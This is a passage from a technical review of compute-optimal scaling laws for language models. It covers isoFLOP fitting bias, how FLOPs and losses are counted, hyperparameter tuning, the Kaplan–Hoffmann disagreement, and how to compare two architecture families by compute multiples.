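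Wu and colleagues used isoFLOP curves as their main estimator and the envelope as a check on the same runs. Comparing the two estimates tests the fitting step, but any fault in the training curves would affect both. They trained their models on text and images together, and each kind of data had its own frontier, so a frontier is specific to a loss as well as to a family. The exponent a was about 0.65 for the text loss. For the multimodal loss, it fell from 0.686 to 0.622 as the ratio of multimodal to text tokens rose from 0.1 to 0.3.

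### Why the parabola misses the minimum

An isoFLOP curve is not a parabola. Let w be the natural logarithm of N/N*, so that w = 0 at the best size, and let s and t be the size and training terms there. At fixed compute the loss is

L = E + s·e^(−αw) + t·e^(βw).

The loss rises at a rate set by α when the model is too small and by β when it is too large. If α and β are equal, the curve is symmetric, and a parabola fitted to a centred set of sizes has its vertex at the optimal size. If they differ, one side is steeper. A parabola is symmetric, so the best fit shifts its vertex towards the flatter side.

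Czech and colleagues derived the size of this shift and measured it on noise-free synthetic data. A third-order expansion of the formula gives nearly the same values. For 15 evenly spaced sizes between N*/k and kN*, the shift in ln N is about 0.114 × (α − β) × (ln k)². It grows with the difference between the exponents and the square of the grid's width on a log scale. Spacing the sizes more closely within the same range would not remove it.

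The shift doesn't depend on the budget, so every N* estimated from the parabolas is off by the same factor. The exponent a is therefore correct, and only the intercept of the fitted line is wrong. For the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, Czech and colleagues found that the intercept was off by 0.3% when model sizes ranged from half to twice the optimum, and by 4.1% when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. The intercept is a logarithm, so the errors in the predicted token count differ slightly. The table gives these errors for two of Czech and colleagues' surfaces, along with values for family X from the third-order formula.

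| Grid around the optimum | α = 0.34, β = 0.28 | α = 0.465, β = 0.155 | Family X |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ to 2 times | −0.3% | −1.7% | +0.1% |
| ¼ to 4 times | −1.3% | −6.5% | +0.4% |
| ⅛ to 8 times | −2.9% | −13.9% | +0.9% |
| 1/16 to 16 times | −5.1% | −23.1% | +1.6% |

The bias is negligible for family X because the family's exponents are nearly equal. It is more serious for image or audio models, whose exponents often differ by a factor of 1.5 or more.

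A grid can also be off-centre, because the optimum isn't known before the experiment. Czech and colleagues studied this on a surface with equal exponents, where the shape of the curve causes no error. When they centred every grid at three times the best token count, sizes spanning a factor of eight either way gave an overestimate of 2.6%. Narrower grids did worse because fewer of their points lay near the true minimum. Widening the grid reduces this error but increases the one caused by unequal exponents.

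Off-centre grids do more damage when the misplacement changes with the budget. If the grid is well centred at the smallest budget and three times too high at the largest, the fitted line tilts, so the exponent is wrong and the error grows with extrapolation. When Czech and colleagues combined off-centre grids with strongly unequal exponents, the two errors sometimes cancelled and sometimes added, and the predicted token count was wrong by as much as 35% at a thousand times the largest budget in the fit.

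They then recovered the isoFLOP points for Llama 3, Meta's family of language models, from the published plot. Fitting parabolas to these points gave a token exponent of 0.5368, which matches the 0.537 that Meta reported. When extrapolated to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs used for the largest model, the parabola fit gave a token count about 60% higher than a surface fitted to the same points. Using that count would waste 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The waste is small relative to the 60% error because the loss changes slowly near its minimum.

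The 60% is a difference between two estimators, assuming the surface is correct. Unequal exponents can't explain it, because they differ by only about 3% in the Llama 3 fit. In a simulation with those exponents and a drifting grid, the waste was just 0.2% of the budget. When Czech and colleagues removed off-centre points and dropped budgets whose curves showed little or no bend, the two estimators gave almost the same answer. Most of the waste therefore came from the experiment's layout, which a researcher can check by looking at where the points lie on each curve.

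### Fitting the surface or the frontier

Czech and colleagues conclude that researchers should fit the whole surface, which avoids the bias from fitting parabolas and makes better use of the data. Even with equal exponents and perfectly centred grids, where both methods are unbiased, the variance of the isoFLOP exponents was about eight times that of the exponents from the surface fit. In a harder test with noise, drifting grids and strongly unequal exponents, the worst error in *a* was 716% for parabolas, 44% for the surface method of Hoffmann and colleagues, and 34% for the simpler search that Czech and colleagues propose.

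*How to scale your HEP ML models* gives the opposite advice, based on a test in which the irreducible loss is known. The physicists trained student networks of increasing width to reproduce the output of a teacher, a fixed network with random weights. They added random noise with a variance of 0.01 to the teacher's output. No student can predict this noise, so the irreducible loss is exactly 0.01. They trained each student on fresh data at every step, with a learning rate tuned for that student.

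As the budget grew, the lowest loss went through three stages: it fell steeply, then followed a straight power law, and bent only very close to the floor. A power law with a floor, fitted to the last stage, put the floor at 0.0101. A surface fitted to the whole grid predicted losses that were too low in the middle stage and then levelled off at 0.011, about 10% above the true floor. One set of exponents could not describe all three stages, so the physicists recommend the envelope and isoFLOP methods, which assume nothing about the loss away from the frontier.

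The two recommendations rest on different assumptions about the formula. Czech and colleagues generated their synthetic data from the additive formula itself, which guaranteed that a surface fit would have the right shape. They list this assumption as a limitation. In the teacher–student test, the formula did not hold over the whole grid. The frontier fit that recovered the floor used only the last stage, while the surface had to fit all the runs, so part of the frontier fit's advantage may come from that choice of runs. With all three methods, the best model size grew roughly as the square root of compute, so the test is stronger evidence against the surface's floor and predicted losses than against its division of the budget.

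A surface fit is the better choice when all the runs lie within the range where the additive formula holds and cover many ratios of tokens to parameters. It is also the only one of the three methods that estimates the loss at points off the frontier, which is needed to draw isoloss curves or calculate how much a poor configuration raises the loss. Direct frontier fits are safer when the grid spans several stages or when the formula leaves systematic errors, but they need enough runs on both sides of each minimum.

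Neither method can find the floor from losses that are still far above it. In the middle stage of the teacher–student test, nothing about the frontier indicated where it would level off, and the physicists' real jet classifiers are still in that stage. This matters little when comparing families at budgets within the experiments, where a 5% error in the best model size would increase the compute family X needs by only about 0.1%. For a forecast far beyond the experiments, fitting both ways shows how much the forecast depends on the method.

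### Where the power law starts and where it bends

At very small budgets there may be no trade-off to measure. The smallest jet classifier, with about 10,000 parameters, kept improving steeply until it had seen a few hundred million jets. Until then, it had the lowest loss at every budget, so the best size was at the edge of the grid and the tangency condition did not apply. A dataset of a few hundred million jets supports a frontier up to about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which is barely inside the scaling regime, the range where the power laws hold.

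The threshold depends on the task. The physicists also compressed each jet into a short list of numbers and trained small classifiers on these lists. For these classifiers, the scaling regime began at about 100,000 jets. Including runs from below the threshold can badly distort the exponents. An earlier study of the same kind of jet classifier had found a = 0.10, which would put nearly all new compute into data. The physicists obtained values near 0.5 with larger datasets and better-tuned training.

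Runs with too little training cause a similar problem for language models. Liu and Gore left such runs out of their fits because the runs clearly did not follow the power laws. Besiroglu and colleagues had dropped their five outliers for a similar reason. These exclusions are reasonable, but the resulting frontier applies only to configurations like those that remain.

The frontier may bend at large budgets. The loss floor alone causes some bending in a plot of loss against compute. On log axes, the slope of family X's loss flattens from −0.072 at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to −0.032 at 3 × 10²¹, even though its excess loss follows an exact power law. A straight line fitted to the losses at small budgets would therefore predict losses that are too low at larger ones.

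A bend in the best model size would matter more, because the additive formula makes log N* exactly linear in log C. Hoffmann and colleagues found such a bend, with N* growing more slowly at high compute. Separate fits to the first, middle and last third of their frontier points gave different projections, and they concluded that the best large models might be even smaller than they had estimated. They also used the bend to explain the low exponent from their surface fit, but the corrected fit has largely removed the need for that explanation. The bend in the envelope remains, and neither the closed forms nor a straight line through isoFLOP minima can represent it.

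### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the fit on many altered copies of the data and recording how much the result varies. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their isoFLOP fit 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the data, and a ranged from 0.462 to 0.534. Over a thousandfold extrapolation in compute, even this small difference in a changes the best model size by a factor of 1.6.

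Each repetition has to be a new fit. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) again recovered the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues from the published figure and found that the interval for *a* was about 0.045 wide, compared with the reported 0.001. It reproduced the narrow interval by starting every repetition from the finished fit instead of searching afresh. This is consistent with early stopping, which Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed was the cause.

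*Using Transformers to Generate 3-Manifold Triangulations* (2026) is a more careful example. It trains models to generate descriptions of three-dimensional spaces built from tetrahedra, and finds the frontier using isoFLOP parabolas. It computes intervals with a wild bootstrap, which keeps the same model sizes and multiplies each run's error by a random factor, so noisier runs stay noisier in every copy. With 1,000 repetitions, a was 0.50 (interval 0.44 to 0.55) and γ was 0.15 (interval 0.13 to 0.17).

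A bootstrap can't detect an error that is the same in every resample, such as a shift in a parabola's vertex or a formula with the wrong shape. The triangulation study therefore repeated the analysis with cubic curves, which allow one side of the minimum to be steeper than the other. It also left out the smallest budget, to test whether the scaling regime starts late, and then the largest, to test whether the trend bends at the top. Such checks are necessary because changing the estimator can move the result outside the reported interval. Hoffmann and colleagues' envelope range for a ends at 0.502, while the corrected surface fit gives 0.513.

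## How compute counts, loss measures and tuning shift a frontier

Comparing two frontiers is fair only if compute and loss are measured the same way for both families and both are tuned comparably well. Small discrepancies can change the result. Family Y needs 20% less compute than family X to reach the same loss, so undercounting X's compute by 20% would make the two families appear equal.

### What 6ND leaves out

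The main omission from 6ND is the compute for attention. For texts of n tokens and a network with l layers of width d, attention adds 6ndl FLOPs per training token in an autoregressive model, where each token attends only to earlier ones. If every token attends to the whole text, it adds about 12ndl.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained autoregressive transformers of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 902 million parameters, on texts of 2,048 tokens. Attention added 10% to 21% to the 6ND estimate of training compute, and 14% for the model with 347 million parameters. In a model of that same shape that attends in both directions, as most text diffusion models do, attention would add 28%, so the model would take about 12% more total compute for the same N and D. Porian and colleagues note that Hoffmann and colleagues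 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the higher attention figure even for autoregressive models, probably because they included comparisons with later tokens.

Recurrent models carry a running summary from one token to the next, so their compute count has no attention term. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) compares transformers with RWKV, a recurrent architecture, and with a spiking version of RWKV whose units output only zeros and ones. It estimates compute as 6ND, which leaves out attention. With texts of 1,024 tokens, this would undercount a small transformer's compute by up to about a tenth, which corresponds to roughly 0.014 nats on the paper's transformer frontier. The measured gap between the transformer and ordinary RWKV is about 0.16 nats, so the error is too small to explain it.

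The 6ND approximation fails for much longer texts, as Li and colleagues warn. In a network with a width of 4,096, attention over 131,072 tokens takes roughly two to three times as much compute as 6ND counts, depending on the design of the layers, even if each token attends only to earlier ones. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 15 do not report how they counted compute or parameters.

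Leaving the output layer, or head, out of the compute count changes the slope of the frontier as well as its position, because it undercounts compute by a much larger fraction for small models than for large ones. The head turns the network's final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its matrix has vocabulary size times width parameters, all of which are used in arithmetic for every token. The input embedding table has the same shape but requires only a lookup. With the 50,432-token vocabulary that Porian and colleagues used, the head holds 94% of the matrix parameters in their smallest model and 8% in their largest.

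Any component that stays large while the rest of the network shrinks can change the slope, even when its compute is counted correctly. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) added layers that represent over 33,000 named concepts, so that people can trace a prediction to the concepts behind it. These layers make up about 89% of the parameters at the 10-million scale but only 4% at 8 billion. The compute formula included both these layers and attention, but the smallest models still had poor losses for their compute, and the exponent of loss against compute went from −0.060 to −0.070 in the autoregressive family. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to these small models and do not treat it as evidence of better scaling.

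Wang and colleagues avoid 6ND by measuring model size as M, the training FLOPs per token at the training sequence length. Total compute is then exactly MD. Their two baselines each use full attention in one layer out of four. The other layers are recurrent in one baseline and attend only to nearby tokens in the other, so parameter counts alone would not give their relative compute. Wang and colleagues count FLOPs for both baselines using the conventions of the Megatron-LM software package.

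### Stored, active and reused parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to only a few of the model's blocks of parameters, called experts. Training compute depends on the parameters that are active for each token, but the model stores all of them. A looped model uses more compute than its stored parameter count suggests, because it applies each parameter in the loop several times per token. The table compares three invented models that each store 1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model has 200 million shared parameters and eight experts of 100 million each, of which two are active per token. The looped model sends each token four times through a block of 800 million parameters and once through the other 200 million.

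| Model | Parameter uses per token | FLOPs per token, without attention | Tokens for 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1 billion | 6 × 10⁹ | 100 billion |
| Mixture of experts | 0.4 billion | 2.4 × 10⁹ | 250 billion |
| Looped transformer | 3.4 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 29 billion |

Using stored parameters as N in 6ND would overstate the mixture-of-experts model's compute by a factor of 2.5 and understate the looped model's by a factor of 3.4. Once C is calculated correctly, the choice of N affects the shape of the isoloss curves and the exponent a, but not a plot of lowest loss against compute. The curve shapes and exponents therefore cannot be compared across families that define N differently.

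The comparison also has to account for the number of experts. Adding experts while keeping the number active per token fixed leaves compute almost unchanged but can lower the loss. Li and colleagues cite work on routed models in which this benefit shrinks beyond a certain number of experts. The frontier can differ depending on whether a researcher fixes the ratio of stored to active parameters as part of the family's definition or searches over it along with N and D.

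### Nats per token and bits per byte

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and tokenizers differ in how much text they put in each token. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each carries more information, so a model that uses them can have a higher loss per token and still predict the text better.

Suppose tokenizer A splits 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens and tokenizer B splits the same text into 200. A model using A has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, and a model using B has a loss of 2.4. The first model's total loss is 500 nats and the second's is 480, so the second model assigned the text a higher probability. Total losses can be compared because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

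Dividing the total by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, gives a common measure:

bits per byte = (L / ln 2) × (tokens in the held-out text / bytes in the held-out text).

Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, so the two models score 0.72 and 0.69 bits per byte. The same scale works for models that read raw bytes without a tokenizer. For one tokenizer and one held-out text, the conversion is a constant factor, so it doesn't change which configuration is best within a family, but it can reverse the order of two families that use different tokenizers.

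Bits per byte computed this way is slightly too high for models with a tokenizer. Most texts can be split into tokens in more than one way, and the model gives some probability to each split, but the calculation includes only the split that the tokenizer produces.

The tokenizer also affects compute. A trillion bytes of text is 250 billion tokens with tokenizer A and 200 billion with tokenizer B, so training a 1-billion-parameter model on it takes 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs with A and 1.2 × 10²¹ with B. B may need a larger vocabulary, and so a larger output layer, which offsets some of the reduction. Li and colleagues suggest measuring data in characters when a study varies the tokenizer.

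Comparing two families also requires measuring their loss on the same held-out text, because some text is easier to predict. Wang and colleagues use one validation set for every architecture and weight its eleven kinds of text equally when averaging the loss. Madsen and colleagues describe the irreducible loss of their autoregressive family, 1.857 nats, as comparable to Hoffmann and colleagues' 1.69. But the two studies used different text, so the similarity of these figures is weak evidence about the models.

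### Losses that are only upper bounds

An autoregressive model gives the exact probability of a text as the product of its next-token probabilities. A masked diffusion model learns to restore tokens hidden at random during training. It can fill in a text in many orders, and the probability of the text is an average over all of them. Calculating that average takes too much compute for all but very short texts.

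Researchers therefore usually report the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which averages the log-probability over orders. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so the ELBO is at most the true log-probability, and its negative is an upper bound on the loss. The true loss of a diffusion model may be lower than the reported one, but the size of the gap cannot be determined from the bound alone.

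The bound has to be estimated by sampling. For validation, Madsen and colleagues drew one masking rate between 0.1% and 99.9% for each batch, hid that share of the tokens, and measured the average loss on the hidden ones. During training they drew rates between 5% and 95%, so their training and validation losses don't match numerically. They warn that the choice of estimator can greatly change the fitted lowest losses. Their diffusion family has a fitted lowest loss of 2.658 nats, 0.8 above that of the autoregressive family, but they don't use this gap to rank the two. They compare each family only with its own version with concept layers, because both versions use the same loss measure.

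If a diffusion model's upper bound on loss is below an autoregressive model's exact loss on the same text, the diffusion model predicts that text better. If the bound is higher, the cause may be worse prediction, a loose bound, or both. Some diffusion designs allow an exact likelihood, which removes the ambiguity.

### Tuning within each cell

The frontier is a two-level optimum, so each cell (a pair of N and D) needs its own best batch size and learning rate. Searching four learning rates and four batch sizes takes 16 runs per cell, or 480 for a grid of 30 cells.

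*How to scale your HEP ML models* replaces most of this search with formulas that predict the best settings. The first step is to remove the effect of model size, because the best learning rate in an ordinary network can change by orders of magnitude as the network grows. The physicists used a scheme, developed from the earlier methods μP and CompleteP, that adjusts the learning rate and other training settings for different parts of the network as width and depth change. In their tests, the best base learning rate then stayed the same across widths but still depended slightly on depth. They removed that dependence by dividing the learning rate by the square root of the relative depth.

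The best learning rate now depended only on batch size and the amount of training data, so the physicists could measure it at one reference size. They trained models over a grid of batch sizes, data amounts and learning rates, and fitted

η* = η₀ × (b/500)^κ × (D/(2 × 10⁷))^−λ,

where b and D count jets. Because a jet contains about 43 tokens on average, the formula also gives the learning rate in terms of the token budget. Larger batches allow a higher learning rate, and longer training calls for a lower one at the same batch size.

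The third step finds the best batch size when the learning rate follows this formula. For the multi-task networks, the best batch size grew roughly as the square root of the token budget. For the networks trained only to classify jets, almost any batch size worked equally well unless it left too few training steps. The physicists also fitted the best ratio of width to depth, which grew roughly as the square root of N. For each new run, they could then choose N and D and calculate the other settings with the formulas.

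The multi-task and classification-only networks differed only in the tasks they learned, but they needed different learning-rate formulas. The multi-task fit has η₀ = 6.05 × 10⁻⁴, κ = 0.429 and λ = 0.098, and the classification-only fit has η₀ = 2.91 × 10⁻⁴, κ = 0.548 and λ = 0.174. For batches of 5,000 jets and 2 billion training jets, the formulas give learning rates of 1.0 × 10⁻³ for the multi-task networks and 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the classification-only networks, so a shared rate would have been wrong for at least one kind.

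Learning-rate formulas from other studies are even less safe to reuse. The jet study lists five laws for the best learning rate, which falls as the token budget grows in two of them and rises in the other three. The studies behind these laws used different optimisers and tuning methods. Wang and colleagues found similar disagreement and fitted a separate law to each of their two baselines. The predicted learning rate still differed from the best measured one by an average of 35% for one baseline and 23% for the other, so they used the predictions as starting points for a search.

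Their fit also shows how much a wrong learning rate raises the loss. At the best batch size, a learning rate that is k times too high or too low adds

ΔL = h × (k + 1/k − 2),

where h depends on model size and tokens. For their Qwen3.5 baseline with about 1.7 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, h is about 0.010. A factor of two then adds 0.005 nats and a factor of four adds 0.023. At a tenth of the size and a tenth of the tokens, h is about twice as large, and a factor of four adds 0.048 nats. A family whose learning rate was wrong by the same factor at every budget would therefore seem to catch up as compute grew.

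### The Kaplan–Hoffmann disagreement

The dispute over how to divide compute between model size and training data in transformers is the clearest evidence that counting and tuning can change a frontier. Kaplan and colleagues' raw results gave an exponent of 0.88 for the growth of optimal model size with compute. Their better-known figure of 0.73 includes a correction for using one batch size throughout. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained about 0.5 and attributed the difference mainly to Kaplan's team using the same learning-rate schedule for all models.

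Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They started with settings close to those of Kaplan and colleagues, reproduced the high exponent on two collections of web text, and then changed the settings in stages. They also extrapolated each fit to Chinchilla's training budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs. The last two columns refer to RefinedWeb.

| Stage | a on RefinedWeb | a on OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter | Predicted best size at Chinchilla's budget |
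|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-style settings | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 | 3 trillion |
| Last-layer compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 | 292 billion |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 | 183 billion |
| Optimiser tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 | 77 billion |

The first correction adds the output layer to both model size and compute. Leaving it out had affected small models most, making it seem that they were much smaller and needed much less compute than they did. As a result, the best size seemed to start very low and grow too quickly with compute.

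The length of warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, also shifts the frontier. Kaplan and colleagues used about 1.57 billion warmup tokens for every model. At small budgets, that was close to or above the best total number of training tokens, so small models had to train longer than they should have to get past warmup. Once budgets were large enough for warmup not to matter, the best token count grew only slowly and most of the extra compute went into model size. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

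Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought decisive, lowered the exponent by only about 0.03. In the final stage, Porian and colleagues went back to a constant learning rate after warmup, but tuned the optimiser for each model size. The original batches of about 524,000 tokens gave small models only a few hundred updates. They reduced the batch to about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model and raised it to 1.3 million for the largest. They also changed the learning rate and β₂, a setting that controls how smoothly the optimiser tracks the size of recent gradients. The exponent then matched Hoffmann and colleagues' value without any learning-rate decay.

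How much each correction changes the exponent depends partly on the order in which the corrections are made. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored the old warmup and count, the exponent was 0.717, close to Kaplan and colleagues' adjusted value. The evidence is stronger for the combined effect than for any one correction's share of it. Li and colleagues point out that each fit uses only 16 training runs and losses interpolated between checkpoints. That criticism doesn't apply to the cosine stage, which used a separate run for each combination of model and budget. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio, although their analysis of the tuning runs suggests the effect is small.

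The lowest losses also changed, though not always along with the exponent. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each reduced the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token at small budgets but had little effect at large ones. Learning-rate decay hardly changed the best division of compute, but it reduced the loss more at larger budgets. Comparing families therefore requires good decay schedules, even if estimating one family's exponent does not.

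The first and last stages also gave almost the same curve of lowest loss against compute. In the first stage, poor settings raised the loss and leaving out the last layer lowered the apparent compute, and the two errors nearly cancelled. A poorly tuned family can therefore produce a plausible frontier.

### How much parameter counting explains

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the disagreement to counting non-embedding parameters at small scale. Their argument needs no new training runs. If a network's depth and width grow together, its non-embedding parameters, n, grow as the cube of the width, while its embedding parameters grow in proportion to the width. The total is therefore

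N = n + ωn^(1/3),

where ω depends on the vocabulary and the network's shape. In very small models the second term dominates, so N grows only as the cube root of n. Substituting this into the usual loss formula replaces α with α/3, and the exponent for the best non-embedding size becomes

a = β/(α/3 + β).

For family X this is 0.76, compared with 0.51 when embeddings are a negligible share of the parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* uses a loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to simulate 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings, which is roughly the range Kaplan and colleagues studied. A power law fitted to the simulated frontier has an exponent close to 0.73. The same loss surface can therefore give either result, depending on which parameters the researcher counts.

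Saunders and colleagues later showed this with real runs of their spiking models. Their exponent was 0.75 when they excluded embeddings and the output layer, 0.62 when they included the output layer, and 0.56 when they counted all parameters. The three fits used the same runs and matched them equally well. But they had only four budgets, and the 0.56 estimate ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 when they left out one budget at a time.

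Both explanations involve the treatment of the output layer. Pearce and Song reproduce the adjusted exponent of 0.73, which already includes a correction for batch size, while Porian and colleagues also explain the raw 0.88. Pearce and Song's small experiments, with up to 5 million parameters, also indicated that learning rates need tuning and that decay isn't essential, but did not identify the warmup problem. *How to scale your HEP ML models* attributes the disagreement to a combination of parameter counts, schedules and uneven tuning.

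Pearce and Song recommend using total parameters and total compute in future studies. Total parameters are a sensible measure of model size, but multiplying them by 6D overstates the compute of small models, because looking up an input embedding takes almost no arithmetic. A study can include all embeddings in N and calculate C by counting the operations the model performs.

### Shared settings or separate tuning

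Established transformers benefit from years of work on learning rates, batch sizes and schedules. A new family trained with those settings may be well above its own frontier, so a comparison between the two reflects tuning as well as architecture. Even a small difference in tuning can change the result, because at 6 × 10²² FLOPs Y's loss is only about 0.01 nats below X's. In a tuning sweep by Wang and colleagues, 11 combinations of learning rate and batch size for one model gave final losses between 2.488 and 2.512 nats. The spread is less than 1%, but family X would need about 22% more compute to reduce its loss from 2.512 to 2.488.

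Partial tuning leaves some of the same doubt. Saunders and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each of their three architectures but used one batch size and schedule for all. The loss gap between spiking and ordinary RWKV fell from 0.34 to 0.23 nats as compute rose from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The spiking models may benefit more from scale, but part of the narrowing could come from tuning, because a poorly suited batch size raises loss most at small budgets. The gap between ordinary RWKV and the transformer stayed at 0.15 to 0.17 nats, which a tuning error that shrinks with scale would not produce.

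There are good practical reasons to use one shared recipe. It requires fewer runs, is easier for other groups to reproduce, and prevents a researcher from favouring a new design by searching longer for its settings. Wang and colleagues offer contributors three levels of tuning. The paper's five compute budgets total 1.44 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so a new architecture needs approximately the following amounts of compute.

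| What the new architecture tunes for itself | Training runs | Total compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Model size and tokens | 20 to 30 | 5.8 to 8.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Model size, tokens, learning rate and batch size (4 × 4 grid) | 320 to 480 | 0.9 to 1.4 × 10²² |

For closely related designs, the options that need less tuning may lose little. At 1.7 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formulas for Wang and colleagues' two baselines give best learning rates within about 6% of each other and best batch sizes within about 20%. But the jet networks' best learning rates differed by a factor of more than two, which shows that a modest change to the training objective can make sharing settings unsafe.

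Full tuning can also take much less compute than a search in every cell. Porian and colleagues' search took 2.04 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, compared with 1.54 × 10²⁰ for one scaling experiment with a constant learning rate. They later concluded that searching only models of up to 57 million parameters would have given similar settings for 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than a tenth of the compute used in that experiment. Their results also suggest that the tuning can be checked by how well the frontier extrapolates. Only the tuned frontier followed a power law with a floor closely enough to extrapolate well, and the loss of a 902-million-parameter model trained beyond the fitted range fell on the predicted curve.

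Tuning remains a major source of uncertainty even when researchers fit a separate frontier to each family. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) does this for several architectures and says that hyperparameter tuning, the assumed irreducible loss and the choice of data probably add more uncertainty than the curve fitting. Wang and colleagues ask contributors to publish failed trials and the settings they searched, so that readers can see how much tuning each architecture received.

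## Measuring the gap between two frontiers

Plotting each family's lowest loss against training compute gives two falling curves, one for each frontier. The vertical distance between them is the loss gap, the difference in loss at equal compute. The horizontal distance gives the compute multiple, which is how many times as much compute family X needs as family Y to reach the same loss. The two measures can show different trends, because if the compute multiple stays constant, the loss gap shrinks as compute grows.

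### Converting a loss gap into a compute multiple

The conversion is simplest when both frontiers have the same irreducible loss E and the same exponent γ. Multiplying a family's compute by m then divides its excess loss by m^γ. Let ρ be X's excess loss divided by Y's at the same compute. X catches up with Y when m^γ = ρ, so the compute multiple is

M = ρ^(1/γ).

At 6 × 10²² FLOPs, X has an excess loss of 0.2354 nats and Y has 0.2262, so ρ is 1.041. Because 1/γ is about 5.6, this 4% difference in excess loss corresponds to a compute multiple of 1.25. X needs 25% more compute than Y to reach the same loss, which is equivalent to Y needing 20% less than X, and papers use both forms.

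The last column below shows how much extra compute X would seem to need if its measured loss were 0.01 nats too high.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss of X | Loss gap, X minus Y | Compute multiple | Effect of a 0.01-nat error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.033 | 0.047 | 1.25 | 5% |
| 10²¹ | 2.306 | 0.019 | 1.25 | 12% |
| 6 × 10²² | 2.053 | 0.009 | 1.25 | 26% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.912 | 0.004 | 1.25 | 76% |

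X needs 25% more compute at every budget, so the shrinking loss gap doesn't mean that it is catching up. The table also shows why estimating compute multiples requires very accurate losses. At 6 × 10²² FLOPs, an error of 0.01 nats is about as large as the whole loss gap between the families. Even rounding the two losses to three decimals before converting them changes the multiple from 1.25 to 1.28.

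Predicted losses are usually less accurate than that. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes an analysis of 485 models from 40 families, which concluded that predictions of a large model's loss from smaller ones have an error of about 4% at best, because training runs vary randomly. For X at 6 × 10²² FLOPs, 4% is 0.08 nats, which corresponds to more than a fivefold error in compute. Comparing two families trained on the same data can be more accurate, because some errors affect both and cancel. *Olmo Hybrid* therefore gives confidence intervals for each loss and for the difference in loss from the transformer.

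### Parallel frontiers

If two families share E, α and β and both need 6ND FLOPs, their excess losses form parallel lines on log axes. Substituting the frontier formula into ρ^(1/γ) gives

M = (A_X/A_Y)^(1/α) × (B_X/B_Y)^(1/β).

For X and Y this is 5 × ¼ = 1.25. The 5 means that one parameter in Y is equivalent to five in X, and the ¼ means that one training token for Y is equivalent to a quarter of a token for X.

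*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares a new architecture, NESTOR, with a mixture-of-experts transformer and assumes common exponents for both. The fitted exponents agree to three digits, and the transformer needs 1.13 to 1.29 times NESTOR's compute at four scales, with no trend. This is consistent with parallel frontiers, although four such scattered measurements could not rule out a slow change in the multiple. Any constant multiple would also apply only at a fixed text length, because NESTOR uses less compute for attention and its advantage grows with longer texts.

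Schwethelm and colleagues ran a fuller test with looped transformers. All four of their architectures perform 20 layers of computation per token. In the looped ones, two layers at each end run once, and a shared block of eight, four or two layers runs two, four or eight times, respectively. At equal width, all four need nearly the same compute per token, but the looped models have far fewer parameters. The researchers trained 29 models of each architecture with one base learning rate, after checking that this added less than 0.005 nats to the loss of any architecture. They also trained the best model of each architecture three times at the largest budget, 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the losses had standard deviations of only 0.001 to 0.003 nats.

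The last column of the table converts the losses at that budget into compute. The conversion uses the ordinary family's fitted loss floor of 1.56 nats and an exponent of about 0.137, which accounts for attention and the output layer.

| Passes through the shared block | Parameters relative to ordinary model of equal width | Loss at largest budget | Loss gap across the six budgets | Compute relative to ordinary model for the same loss |
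|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 100% | 2.311 | | 1 |
| 2 | 61% | 2.340 | 0.03 to 0.06 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 41% | 2.362 | 0.05 to 0.08 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 31% | 2.403 | 0.09 to 0.12 | 2.3 |

The gaps are widest at the smallest budget, but this alone doesn't show that looped models catch up as compute grows. The ordinary family's excess loss falls by about 40% over this range, so a constant compute multiple would shrink the four-pass gap from 0.08 to just under 0.05 nats, close to the observed value. The eight-pass gap shrinks less than it would under a constant multiple, which would mean its multiple rises from about 1.9 to 2.3.

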